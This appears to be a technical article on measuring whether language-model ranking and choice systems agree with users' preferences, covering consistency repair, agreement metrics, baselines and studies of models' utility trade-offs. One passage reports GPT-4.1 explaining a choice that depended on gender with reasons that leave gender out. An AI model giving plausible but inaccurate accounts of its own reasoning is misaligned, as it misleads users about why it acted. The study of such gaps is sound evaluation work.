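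Even after this training, 4.6 per cent of sets of five contained a cycle. If the same rate held for the 40 car objects, about 30,000 of their 658,008 sets of five would contain one. Training therefore doesn't replace a stored ranking where the developer can build one. It is more useful for the purchasing agent, which can't rank all its options in advance. It also helps with sorting methods that use few comparisons, because each bad comparison affects their results more. In a test on search results, the correlation between a sorting algorithm's output and the reference ranking was 0.19 with the untrained model, 0.58 after training on noisy comparisons and 0.61 after training on repaired ones.

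In these tests, asking the models to reason first lowered the share of cycle-free sets of summaries for all ten models, for example from 93 to 79 per cent for DeepSeek-V2. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models applied a different standard each time they reasoned about a pair. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests in *Sparks of Rationality* suggest the opposite effect for models with built-in reasoning.

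### Is the model consistent, or only the system?

One objection to repairing answers afterwards is that the resulting consistency is not evidence about the model. If coin flips replaced the model's answers, Pairwise-Score would still produce a ranking, and choices from it would satisfy α and β. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Any method of combining comparisons returns a ranking, whether or not the comparisons were reliable. If the comparisons contain many cycles, a household's place in the queue depends on how the method happens to resolve those cycles.

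The reply is that users deal with the whole system, and the model is only one part of it. A driver who gets the same recommendation after someone removes the keys doesn't care whether the model or the code kept it the same. A stored ranking also protects a customer from a money pump, even if the model's answers contained cycles. This reply is right as far as α and β are concerned.

But once the code guarantees consistency, passing a consistency test is no longer evidence that the model has understood the user, because the coin would pass too. The developer has to measure agreement with the user separately. In the car experiment, Pairwise-Score agreed with the user's strict preferences slightly more often than GPT-4's raw answers did.

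The raw answers also remain worth testing. Pokharel and colleagues recommend Kendall and Smith's *coefficient of consistency*,

ζ = 1 − T/T_max,

where T is the number of triples that form a cycle and T_max is the largest number possible. For 40 options, at most 2,660 of the 9,880 triples can form a cycle. Coin tosses would produce about 2,470, which gives a ζ of 0.07, while a model with no cycles scores 1. A developer can estimate ζ cheaply from a sample of about 30 options before paying for the full set of comparisons.

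They also recommend building the ranking twice from separate comparisons and checking whether the results match. The model with the most repeatable rankings is not always the one with the highest ζ. Among three small open models, Llama 3 (8B) had the highest ζ on all four sets of cases. Qwen2.5 (7B) had the lowest ζ on three of them, but its rankings were the most similar from one run to the next on all four. A ranking can be stable despite many cycles in the underlying comparisons if the model contradicts itself in the same way every time.

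The developer can also count how many answers the repair changed. In the rain example with three ties, Pairwise-Score reverses one of the model's seven strict answers, and Pairwise-SCC turns all seven into ties. A fairer baseline is the smallest number of answers that any ranking would have to reverse, which is zero here because the strict answers contain no cycle. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses this minimum to compare prompts. The model's answers were more consistent than random ones with every prompt, but small changes in wording affected how consistent they were.

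In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) reword each prompt, filter out inconsistent patterns of comparisons and rank what is left. Filtering may well improve the ranking, but any measure of consistency should use the unfiltered answers, because the filter removes contradictions before they can be counted.

*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) estimates a model's error rate from the distance between its win counts and those of a perfect ranking. For five options, a strict ranking gives Pairwise-Score totals of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, whereas the model in the rain example scored 3, 2.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. This comparison is fair only if the true ranking has no ties. A model that matched the rain user exactly would score 3.5, 3.5, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the method would count its correct ties as errors.

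## Scoring agreement between a model's choices and a user's preferences

To score agreement, a developer has to compare the system's ranking with the user's own and decide what counts as a disagreement. Karnysheva and colleagues define two standards. A choice function is *partially aligned* with a user if it shares all the user's strict preferences:

if x ≻_u y, then x ≻_c y,

where ≻_u is the user's strict preference and ≻_c is the one read off the system's choices. It is *fully aligned* if the converse holds too, so that the system also treats as equal whatever the user treats as equal. In the rain example, Agent 2, which has no ties, is partially but not fully aligned with the user. Agent 1, which puts the jacket among the useless objects, is neither.

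A system is partially aligned exactly when everything it returns, from any menu, is among the user's best available options. Suppose a partially aligned system picked z from a menu that also contained w, and the user strictly preferred w. Picking z when w is available means z ≿_c w, but partial alignment requires w ≻_c z, so this cannot happen. Conversely, suppose a system returns only the user's best available options. If the user strictly prefers x to y, the system never picks y when x is available, and it picks x from {x, y}, so x ≻_c y.

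A user who wants one good recommendation therefore needs only partial alignment. Full alignment matters when the system's behaviour depends on which options the user considers equally good. For example, Karnysheva's team want the car assistant to remind a driver heading into rain to pack an umbrella, but not if there is already a raincoat in the car. An assistant that ranks the umbrella strictly above the raincoat might send the driver back indoors for an umbrella they don't need. A purchasing agent that correctly ranks two products as equally good can buy the cheaper one, while an agent that wrongly ranks one above the other may pay more.

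### Counting the disagreements

Few systems will meet either standard on every pair, so we need to measure how far they fall short. A pair of options is *discordant* if the system reverses the user's strict preference. It is *weakly discordant* if the system ties two options when the user strictly prefers one, or ranks one above the other when the user ranks them equally. On all other pairs, the system and the user agree.

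Karnysheva and colleagues build one score for each standard from these counts. *Strict preference overlap* (SPO) is the share of the user's strict preferences that the system also holds strictly:

SPO = pairs in agreement / all pairs the user ranks strictly.

The *penalised Kendall distance* charges 1 for each reversal and p, a number between 0 and 1, for each weakly discordant pair:

K = reversed pairs + p × (tied preferences + split ties).

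An SPO of 1 means partial alignment, and a K of 0 means full alignment. The rain user has eight strict preferences and two ties, which gives these scores at p = 0.5:

| | Agreed | Tied | Reversed | Split ties | SPO | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tie everything | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Random strict ranking, on average | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |

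K is the same for both agents whatever the value of p, because it penalizes losing a preference as much as inventing one. A developer who thinks one error is worse than the other needs a separate penalty for each. *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings* (Bansal and Fernández-Baca, 2008) counts the two kinds of error separately before adding them up, and the separate counts are worth publishing.

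The two scores also reward different behaviour when the system is unsure. Breaking a tie never lowers SPO, because a tied preference already counts as a miss, so a system designed to maximise SPO should always guess. Under K with p = 0.5, guessing helps only if the guess is more likely than not to be right. Let a be the probability that the user strictly prefers x to y, b the probability that they strictly prefer y to x, and t the probability that they rank the two equally. Tying x and y gives an expected penalty of (a + b)/2, and ranking x above y gives b + t/2. The second penalty is lower when a > b + t, which is equivalent to a > 1/2 because the three probabilities sum to 1.

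K adds no penalty when the system has no relation between two options, for instance because both replies were invalid, since such a pair is neither reversed nor tied. A model that never gave a valid reply would therefore score 0, the best possible score. Invalid pairs need their own penalty, or at least a separate count.

### What the penalty p does

The value of p sets the penalty for a tie relative to a reversal. At p = 1, every pair with the wrong relation counts the same. At p = 0, ties add no penalty, so a system that ties everything gets a perfect score. In the rain example, tying everything gives a penalty of 8p and a random strict ranking averages 4 + 2p, so tying everything scores better than guessing whenever p is below two thirds.

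There is also a mathematical reason to avoid small values of p. A distance is a *metric* if, among other things, it obeys the triangle inequality, which says that going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly. Cicirello (2019), in *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance*, reports the result that Ronald Fagin and four co-authors proved in 2006:

- K is a metric when p is between 0.5 and 1.
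- K is only a "near metric" when p is above 0 but below 0.5.
- K is not a distance at all when p is 0, because two different rankings can then be at distance 0.

Two options, x and y, are enough to show why the limit is 0.5. They can be ranked in three ways: x above y, x tied with y, and y above x. The distance from the first ranking to the last is 1, but the two steps through the tie add up to 2p. If p is below 0.5, that sum is less than 1 and the triangle inequality fails. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003), an earlier paper on lists that rank only the leading items, explains that a near metric still satisfies a relaxed version of the inequality.

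The triangle inequality is useful when a developer updates a model. Suppose the old model's ranking is at distance 150 from the user's, and the new model's ranking is at distance 20 from the old one. If p is at least 0.5, the new ranking is at most 170 from the user's, and the developer can work this out without asking the user anything more.

Karnysheva's team set p to 0.5, the smallest value that gives a metric. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), which compares the rankings that different groups of voters produce, also counts a tie as half a reversal.

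### The car study

The preferences in the car study came from a single "model user", who sorted the 40 objects into at most four indifference classes in each context, with an average of 3.56 across the 23 contexts. Karnysheva and colleagues tested the November 2023 preview of GPT-4, the December 2023 release of Gemini Pro, and a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. All three date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to how a late-2026 model would score, but the same scoring problems will arise with any model.

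The first table gives the average SPO for the five procedures, where higher is better. Each average covers only the contexts with valid responses, which is all 23 unless the cell gives another number.

| SPO | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-Score | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Pairwise-SCC | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Pairwise-Test | 0.80 (21 contexts) | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Pointwise | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
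| Listwise | 0.94 (7 contexts) | 0.83 (2 contexts) | no valid response |

Pairwise-Score, which ranks objects by their wins and ties, did best among the procedures that always worked. With GPT-4, it missed 15 per cent of the user's strict preferences in an average context. It also did better than the unrepaired answers of Pairwise-Test, which Karnysheva's team take as evidence that resolving contradictions in the model's answers brings its choices closer to what the user wants.

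The evidence that Pairwise-Score improves on Pairwise-Test is weak for GPT-4 and Gemini. The best prompt for Pairwise-Score let the model reply "none" and the best prompt for Pairwise-Test did not, so the gains of 0.05 and 0.08 could come from the prompt. The comparison is cleaner for Llama 2, where both procedures used the same prompt and SPO rose from 0.21 to 0.68. Some of that rise comes from breaking ties. Breaking ties at random would have raised SPO to at most about 0.61, and only if every preference the raw answers missed was a tie rather than a reversal. The scores therefore did somewhat better than random tie-breaking, presumably because each score pools an object's results against 39 others.

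Listwise has the highest score in the table, but that score covers only the seven contexts in which the model ranked all 40 objects, and those may have been the easy ones. If we count the 16 failures as zero, GPT-4's average falls from 0.94 to 0.29. The fairest comparison would score every procedure on those same seven contexts.

All these figures are also somewhat too high, because each cell shows the best of several prompts. The same 23 contexts seem to have been used both to pick the prompt and to score it. If so, part of each score is luck that would not carry over to new contexts.

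The second table gives K at p = 0.5, where lower is better, for the three procedures that produced valid responses in every context. Brackets show the average number of indifference classes where Karnysheva's team report it for each model.

| K (classes) | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-Score | 241.5 (24.5) | 253.5 (6.56) | 254.1 |
| Pairwise-SCC | 170.7 (2.04) | 167.4 (2.04) | 176.9 (1.04) |
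| Pointwise | 191.6 (3.95) | 208.0 (3.34) | 182.1 |

Pairwise-SCC, which had by far the lowest SPO, has the best K with every model. Karnysheva and colleagues recommend it for applications that need full alignment, and Pairwise-Score for those where partial alignment is enough. Whether to accept the first recommendation depends on how good a K of 167.4 is.

### What tying everything would score

K has no fixed maximum, so Karnysheva's team give two reference points. The first is 40² = 1,600, an upper bound on the number of pairs. This counts every pair twice and includes each object paired with itself, so there are only 780 distinct pairs. The second is 568, the average score of a system that inverts the user's preferences.

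They do not report the score of a system that ties all 40 objects, but we can infer it from the published figures. Such a system pays half a point for each of the user's strict preferences and nothing for the ties, so we need the number of strict preferences, S. If the inverted ranking was strict, it reversed all S of them and split the other 780 − S pairs:

S + 0.5 × (780 − S) = 568, so S = 356.

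The user then has about 356 strict preferences and 424 ties in an average context, and tying everything scores about 178.

This inference is uncertain because the paper describes an inversion that leaves ties unchanged, in which case S would be 568 and tying everything would score 284. Llama 2's result with Pairwise-SCC distinguishes between the two readings. It averaged 1.04 classes over 23 contexts, or 24 classes in all, so it tied all 40 objects in 22 contexts and divided them into two classes in the other. Dividing 40 objects into two classes affects at most 400 pairs, by half a point each, which can move the average over 23 contexts by no more than about 9 points. The system scored 176.9, so tying everything must score between 168 and 186, which is consistent with 178 but not with 284.

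This check depends on a correct class count, and some of the published counts disagree. Gemini's Pairwise-Score has 18.4 classes in the SPO results and 6.56 in the K results, although the prompt was the same. Still, two separate methods give nearly the same figure.

The best published score, 167.4, is therefore only about 6 per cent better than the score of a system that never expresses a preference, or at most 10 per cent better using the upper end of the range. GPT-4's score with Pairwise-SCC is about 4 per cent better. All the Pairwise-Score and Pointwise scores are worse than 178, though Llama 2's Pointwise score is too close to 178 to be sure of the order.

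Karnysheva's team also write that Pairwise-SCC respects the user's preferences and ties for the vast majority of pairs. But with Gemini and the same prompt, its SPO was 0.11, so it missed roughly 317 of the 356 strict preferences. Those misses alone are about 40 per cent of all 780 pairs. Most of the pairs it gets right are ties, and a system that has no information about rain can also get every tie right.

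### Why K favours a system that knows nothing

The user ranks the two objects equally in more than half of all pairs, which is natural when most of the 40 objects have nothing to do with a given context. For example, classes of 5, 4, 2 and 29 equally ranked objects would give 357 strict preferences and 423 ties.

With so many ties, a ranking without ties does badly on K even if it matches all 356 strict preferences. It would still split 424 ties and score 212, which is worse than the 178 for tying everything. Changing p cannot reverse this order, because the two scores are 424p and 356p.

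Most of Pairwise-Score's penalty probably comes from distinguishing between objects that the user ranks equally. If GPT-4's SPO of 0.85 also held with the slightly different prompt used for its K score, the ranking missed about 53 strict preferences, which account for at most 53 points of the penalty. The other 190 or so points came from distinguishing between equally ranked objects.

The Pairwise-Score and Pointwise rankings still reflect something about the user's preferences. A random strict ranking of 40 objects scores 390 on average, and GPT-4's Pairwise-Score ranking scored 241.5. Its problem is that it makes far too many distinctions. A developer could test this by merging objects with similar scores into four classes and measuring K again.

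Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, found the same weakness in a much smaller example. One person ranks four options x₁ to x₄ from best to worst. A second person swaps x₂ and x₄, which reverses three pairs. A third ranks all four equally, which ties all six pairs. If a reversal counts as 1 and a tie as one half, both are at distance 3 from the first person. But of the eleven menus with at least two options, the second person makes the same choice as the first from seven, and the third person from none.

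Other distances for rankings with ties would not necessarily solve the problem. Bansal and Fernández-Baca describe one that takes the number of reversals and adds either the number of tied preferences or the number of split ties, whichever is larger. Tying everything would score 356 on this distance, and the otherwise perfect strict ranking would score 424. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* proves that several such distances are within constant multiples of one another. That result is useful for designing fast algorithms, but it can't be used to determine whether a score of 167 is meaningfully better than one of 178.

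### Measures that treat ties differently

*Goodman and Kruskal's gamma* leaves ties out altogether. It uses only the pairs that both the user and the system rank strictly:

gamma = (agreed − reversed) / (agreed + reversed).

Both rain agents score a perfect 1 because neither reverses any of the user's preferences. Gamma is useful for checking whether a system's stated preferences can be trusted, but it doesn't measure how many it states. A system that ranked one pair of objects correctly and tied the rest would also score 1.

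*Kendall's tau-b* keeps the same numerator but lowers the score for ties on only one side:

tau-b = (agreed − reversed) / √(strict pairs of the user × strict pairs of the system).

Agent 1's tau-b is 6/√(8 × 6) = 0.87 and Agent 2's is 8/√(8 × 10) = 0.89. A random strict ranking scores 0 on average. A system cannot score well by tying everything, because the denominator is then 0 and tau-b is undefined. This makes tau-b useful alongside K when the user has many ties.

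The drawback of tau-b is that a system without ties cannot score 1 unless the user has no ties either. For a user with 356 strict preferences among 780 pairs, the maximum tau-b for a strict ranking is √(356/780), or 0.68. A reader who didn't know this would think a score of 0.65 mediocre, although it is close to the maximum.

### Whether the top choice is right

A ranking can score well on pairs and still produce bad recommendations, which are what users see. For example, a system could get everything right for the user with classes of 5, 4, 2 and 29 objects, except that it puts one of the 29 irrelevant objects at the top. This reverses only 11 of the 357 strict preferences, so SPO is 0.97. K is 25, far better than any result in the car study. Yet the system recommends that object whenever it is in the car, even when all the relevant objects are there too.

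A direct measure of agreement is how often a single recommendation is among the user's best available options. If a system returns several options, we can assume it picks one at random. Over the 26 rain menus with at least two objects, Agent 2 is always right and Agent 1 is right 94 per cent of the time. A system that ranks all options equally, and so picks at random, is right 49 per cent of the time.

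Researchers who need more than one recommendation often use top-K overlap, the share of the system's K highest-ranked options that are also among the user's top K. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) uses this measure and tau-b to compare a language model's ratings of candidates in a matching market with those of a reference model. It warns against comparing overlaps between pools of different sizes, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the number of candidates. For a top three, the expected overlap is 30 per cent with 10 candidates and 6 per cent with 50.

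Ties complicate this measure. The rain user has no single favourite, and if a test arbitrarily records the umbrella as the right answer, a system that recommends the raincoat will be marked wrong. Counting any of the user's best options as correct avoids this error for a single recommendation. For a longer list, the test has to accept every set of options that could form the user's top K.

### Weighting by the menus that occur

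A disagreement near the top of a ranking changes more choices than one near the bottom. Nishimura and Ok give an example with five options and no ties. Two people who disagree only about the order of the top two options choose differently from eight menus, but if they disagree only about the order of the bottom two, they choose differently from just one. The ordinary Kendall distance is the same in both cases.

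They propose measuring distance by counting the options on each menu that either the system or the user would choose but the other would not, then adding up these counts over all menus. Agent 1 is at distance 4 from the rain user, Agent 2 at 9, and a system that ties everything at 40. The largest possible distance between two rankings of five options, with ties allowed, is 70. Agent 1 now scores better than Agent 2 because its errors appear only when both the umbrella and the raincoat are missing, while Agent 2 leaves out the umbrella whenever both are present. Whether leaving out an equally good option counts as an error again depends on whether the system uses ties.

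Giving all menus equal weight is rarely realistic. With 40 objects, most menus contain about 20 of them, so the count would depend almost entirely on the top few objects. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard, 2019) counts only menus up to a chosen size. If the largest size is two, the measure is the ordinary Kendall distance. *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (Aveni, Crippa and Principi, 2024) lets the weight depend on the size of the menu and on the options involved. Both distances are defined for rankings without ties, and both papers give formulas that avoid listing every menu.

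A developer who knows how often each menu occurs can weight the menus by those frequencies. Gilbert's team describe earlier work on elections in which candidates may drop out, where each menu is weighted by the probability that exactly those candidates remain. To apply the same idea to a car, suppose a driver always has a jacket, a laptop and keys, and has the umbrella and the raincoat on one trip in ten each, independently. On the 81 per cent of trips with neither, Agent 1 picks at random among the other three items. It therefore makes a good recommendation on only 46 per cent of trips, down from 94 per cent when all menus counted equally. Agent 2 still makes a good recommendation on every trip.

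Karnysheva and colleagues acknowledge that their data include no weights for contexts or objects. They add that SPO and K could include such weights, but that measuring how often an application chooses correctly requires a different metric.

The table compares the measures on the rain example.

| Measure | What it measures | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Tie everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Share of the user's strict preferences the system holds | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
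| K, p = 0.5 | Errors over all pairs, with ties at half weight | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gamma | Reliability of the preferences the system states | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Tau-b | Agreement on order, reduced by one-sided ties | 0.87 | 0.89 | undefined |
| Single recommendation | How often the pick is among the user's best | 94% | 100% | 49% |
| Difference over all menus | Options wrongly added or left out | 4 | 9 | 40 |

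The success rate weighted by real menus is the most relevant measure for an assistant that makes one recommendation at a time, and SPO is a reasonable substitute when the menus are unknown. K or the difference over menus is more suitable for a system that shows all equally good options, or uses a second criterion such as price to choose among them. None of these measures accounts for how much worse one option is than another, so recommending the jacket instead of the umbrella counts the same as recommending the keys. To distinguish these errors, a developer needs the user to rate the objects as well as rank them.

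### Baselines to report

Whichever measure a developer uses, readers need to see what systems without any knowledge of the user would score. Four such baselines take little effort to compute:

- *Tie everything.* This scores 0 on SPO and p times the number of strict preferences on K. A system that does worse on K has added more errors than information.
- *A random strict ranking.* This averages 0.5 on SPO. At p = 0.5, its average K is half the number of pairs, however many ties the user has.
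- *The system's own ranking with the objects shuffled.* This keeps the number and sizes of the classes but removes everything the system knows about the objects. A shuffled Agent 1 averages 0.3 on SPO and 4.6 on K, compared with its real scores of 0.75 and 1.
- *One fixed ranking for every context.* Some objects, such as a phone, may be useful nearly everywhere.

The shuffled ranking is needed because ties alone change the scores. At p = 0.5, an uninformed ranking of the 40 car objects can average from 390, if no objects are tied, down to about 178, if all are. Two systems with different numbers of classes can therefore differ in K by a hundred points even if neither matches the user's preferences better. For a system that cannot return ties, it also helps to report the best score that any strict ranking could reach, which is about 212 in the car study.

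The developer should compute these baselines separately for each context, because the scale of the scores differs between a context where the user sorts the objects into two classes and one where the user sorts them into four. Publishing the five counts behind the scores (agreed, tied, reversed, ties kept and ties split) would let others recalculate K with any p, as well as SPO, gamma and tau-b.

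The car study reports none of the four baselines. The fixed ranking would be especially informative because the assistant is supposed to adapt its choices to the destination and the weather. If one list of generally useful objects scored as well as GPT-4 across all 23 contexts, GPT-4's score of 0.85 would be no evidence that the assistant did so.

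## Acting on preferences that a user has only described

SPO and the penalised Kendall distance compare a system's choices with a ranking that the user has supplied. Few users will sort 40 objects into classes before a drive. They are more likely to write a sentence or two and leave the model to infer the rest. Suppose a traveller can take an eight-hour flight for $250 or a five-hour flight for $360. There are then four things to keep apart:

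| | Example |
|---|---|
| What the user says | "I want a short flight, but price matters" |
| What the user chooses when booking in person | the five-hour flight |
| What the model says the user wants | to pay up to $30 for each hour saved |
| What the model chooses for the user | the eight-hour flight |

The model in this example is consistent. The shorter flight saves three hours, worth $90 at the model's rate, but costs $110 more, so the model booked the longer one. That was the wrong flight, because the user never gave a rate and the model's guess was too low. Comparing the model's statement with its own choice would not reveal the error.

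Written descriptions still have advantages. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026) argues that people form preferences over the features of items, not over the items themselves. A sentence can name a feature directly and apply to products the user has never seen. But *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* points out that a model never observes the preferences themselves, only proxies such as the prompt, past behaviour and demographic information.

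### Turning a sentence into dollars

Some systems have a language model convert a user's description into numbers, fit a utility function to those numbers, and choose the option that scores highest. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether any single utility function can reproduce the numbers. They wrote three short customer descriptions for each of three purchases: flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One traveller, for example, is willing to pay "somewhat more" for a shorter flight. They then asked six models two kinds of question. In the first, they described a single item without a price and asked for the most this user would pay. In the second, they described two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

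Answers to the two kinds of question should agree. Suppose a model answers that the traveller would pay at most $300 for the eight-hour flight and $450 for the five-hour one. At the listed prices of $250 and $360, the eight-hour flight leaves the traveller $50 better off and the five-hour flight $90, so the price of the five-hour flight could rise by $40 before the traveller became indifferent between them. If the model, asked directly, answers that the five-hour flight would have to become $20 cheaper to reach indifference, its two answers differ by $60 and imply different choices of flight.

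A second test uses only comparisons. Suppose we add a flight that takes six and a half hours and costs $300. If the model answers that the new flight is $10 better than the eight-hour flight, and that the five-hour flight is $10 worse than the new one, then the five-hour and eight-hour flights should be equally good. If the model answers minus $20 when asked to compare those two directly, its answers are inconsistent.

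Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and averaged the answers to reduce random variation. To test the answers jointly, they gave each item one dollar value, choosing the set of values that best fit all the averages, and measured the typical misfit. They did this separately for each of the nine descriptions and checked whether the misfit was larger than random variation would produce. The table gives the misfit as a percentage of the average listed price. The last column shows in how many of 48 comparisons the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

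| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Descriptions failed | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 9 of 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 9 of 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 9 of 9 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 9 of 9 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 9 of 9 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 4 of 9 | 1 |

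No model's answers fit a single set of dollar values across all nine descriptions. Qwen failed on the fewest descriptions, but this is not evidence of consistency, because noisy answers make a real contradiction harder to detect. On apartments, Qwen passed and GPT-5.5 failed even though Qwen's answers fit worse, which can only happen if Qwen's answers varied more from call to call.

The hotel figures are high partly because of the design. There were only three hotel rooms, rated half a star, 2.8 stars and five stars, at prices from $100 to $1,000 a night. The hotel fit had only three values to adjust for 23 questions, so it had less freedom than the flight fit, which had 19 values for 38 questions. If the errors were random and equally large, this would raise the misfit by about a third, which explains only part of a gap of four times or more.

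A large misfit in dollars does not necessarily change which offer a model recommends. Across all six models, the recommendation reversed in one of 72 hotel comparisons and 12 of 108 flight comparisons. The hotel offers were probably so far apart in value that even a $100 error left the same offer ahead. On flights, Claude Opus 4.8 had a misfit of under 5 per cent but reversed its recommendation in 5 of 18 comparisons. The number of reversals is therefore the more useful measure for a developer whose agent only has to pick the better offer, and the misfit in dollars is more useful if the agent negotiates prices.

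The path test gave milder results, and no model had more than four reversals in 96 comparisons. But errors grew when Ford and colleagues split one change into many small ones. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps was 8 per cent of the price with two steps and 36 per cent with 16. They tried this on only four paths, so the figures are rough. Still, an agent that searches by making a series of small improvements could end up with an option that the same model would not recommend if asked directly.

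The tests assume that a dollar is worth the same to the user whatever they buy. This isn't true for someone on a tight budget. A traveller with $400 in the bank can't pay more than $400 for any flight, however good, so the "most they would pay" understates how much better the best flights are. A model that took this into account would fail the test for a good reason. But none of the descriptions mentions a fixed budget in dollars, so budget limits are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

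Ford and colleagues collected no human data, so we don't know whether asking for a score for each object, as Pointwise does, or asking for comparisons between pairs gives the more faithful answer. Both methods can produce good rankings and still recommend different flights to the same customer. When they do, the agent could settle the matter by asking the customer one question.

### What models report about their own trade-offs

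A possible alternative to such tests is to ask the model how it is weighing price against time. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, checked whether models can answer that kind of question, using medical decisions about heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate prompt, whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

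A rational decision depends on the probability and on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 4, and deferring costs 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, the expected costs are

diagnose: 1 − p  rule out: 4p  defer: 0.5.

The action with the lowest expected loss is to rule out the illness when p is below 12.5 per cent, to diagnose it when p is above 50 per cent, and to defer in between. Yamin and colleagues used each model's probabilities and decisions to infer the losses that best explained those decisions, then counted how often the model had chosen the action with the lowest expected loss. They also asked each model to state its losses and repeated the count using the stated losses.

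| Model | Decisions matching fitted costs | Decisions matching stated costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% |

Part of this gap is automatic, because the fitted costs came from the same decisions that they then had to match. The fitted column can also show high agreement for a model that hardly discriminates between patients. Some models deferred almost every time in some of the settings, and a deferral cost of nearly zero fits that behaviour perfectly. Neither point explains why the stated costs matched so poorly. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning would have matched its own stated costs more often by choosing among the three actions at random, and on diabetes its stated costs matched none of its decisions. In general, models overstated how much worse they treated a missed illness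 than a false alarm.

The trade-off also changed when Yamin and colleagues gave each model its own earlier probability estimate in the prompt and asked for the decision again. The share of decisions that fitted one set of costs rose to between 85 and 100 per cent. But the models also deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen, although the patient and the consequences were the same. A cost function measured with one prompt may not describe the same model with another.

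Older models show a similar gap between general principles and particular choices. In *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then made choices in concrete cases. On average, the probability of following a principle differed by 37 percentage points between the general question and the cases for GPT-4.1, and by 36 for Gemini. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's general answers and its choices were always opposite. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral.

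Some of these gaps are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 approved of sacrificing one person for five but would not swerve a car into two people to save five, and someone could consistently hold both views. Another general question is whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, but in its cases the model has to choose as a named person, which is a different question.

In the dating cases, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when the prompt cast it as Peter and the richer partner when the prompt cast it as Kate, with the same looks and income in both prompts. When asked why, it cited compatibility and long-term stability but not gender, the only thing that had changed. A customer who asks a purchasing agent why it passed over a product could likewise get a plausible answer that leaves out the real reason.

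### Giving the model exact trade-offs

A user could instead state their trade-offs in numbers, so that the model doesn't have to guess them. Yamin and colleagues tested this by putting a cost function in the prompt. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved towards the stated ones, but often stopped short or went too far. GPT-5's implied costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of settings at high reasoning effort and in 25 per cent at minimal effort. DeepSeek R1's did so more often than GPT-5's at either effort level.

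They could also explain why following the instruction helped less than it should have. They predicted how much a model's losses would fall if it fully adopted the stated costs, and this prediction had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reduction. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs the model had actually adopted. Most of the shortfall therefore came from models using costs other than those they were given, and less from erratic decisions.

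A developer who knows the user's costs can avoid this problem by asking the model only for the probability and using a few lines of code to pick the action with the lowest expected cost. The decisions will then follow the user's costs exactly, though they will be only as good as the model's probabilities. This method doesn't help when the user's wishes are hard to write as a formula, which is a common reason for using a language model.

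Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights instead of its prompt, can install a numerical preference more precisely. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have two different attitudes to risk. For each pair of portfolios, they computed the log odds with which an investor with the target attitude would choose A over B:

log odds = κ × (difference in expected return − β × difference in risk).

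Here β is the target risk aversion and κ controls how decisively the investor chooses. Training adjusted the model's weights to reduce the squared difference between these log odds and the model's own. The researchers then measured β again on portfolios not used in training.

| | Target β | Measured β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly risk-neutral | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| More cautious | 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

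The untrained model had a β of about 0.009, so training moved both versions most of the way to their targets. Buchanan and Foster write that each target lies within the 95 per cent confidence interval, but by their own figures both targets are more than three standard errors from the measured values. The differences are still too small to matter to an investor. Training also made the model treat identical portfolios more equally, but it made the cautious version slightly less transitive and its odds less stable when a third portfolio was added.

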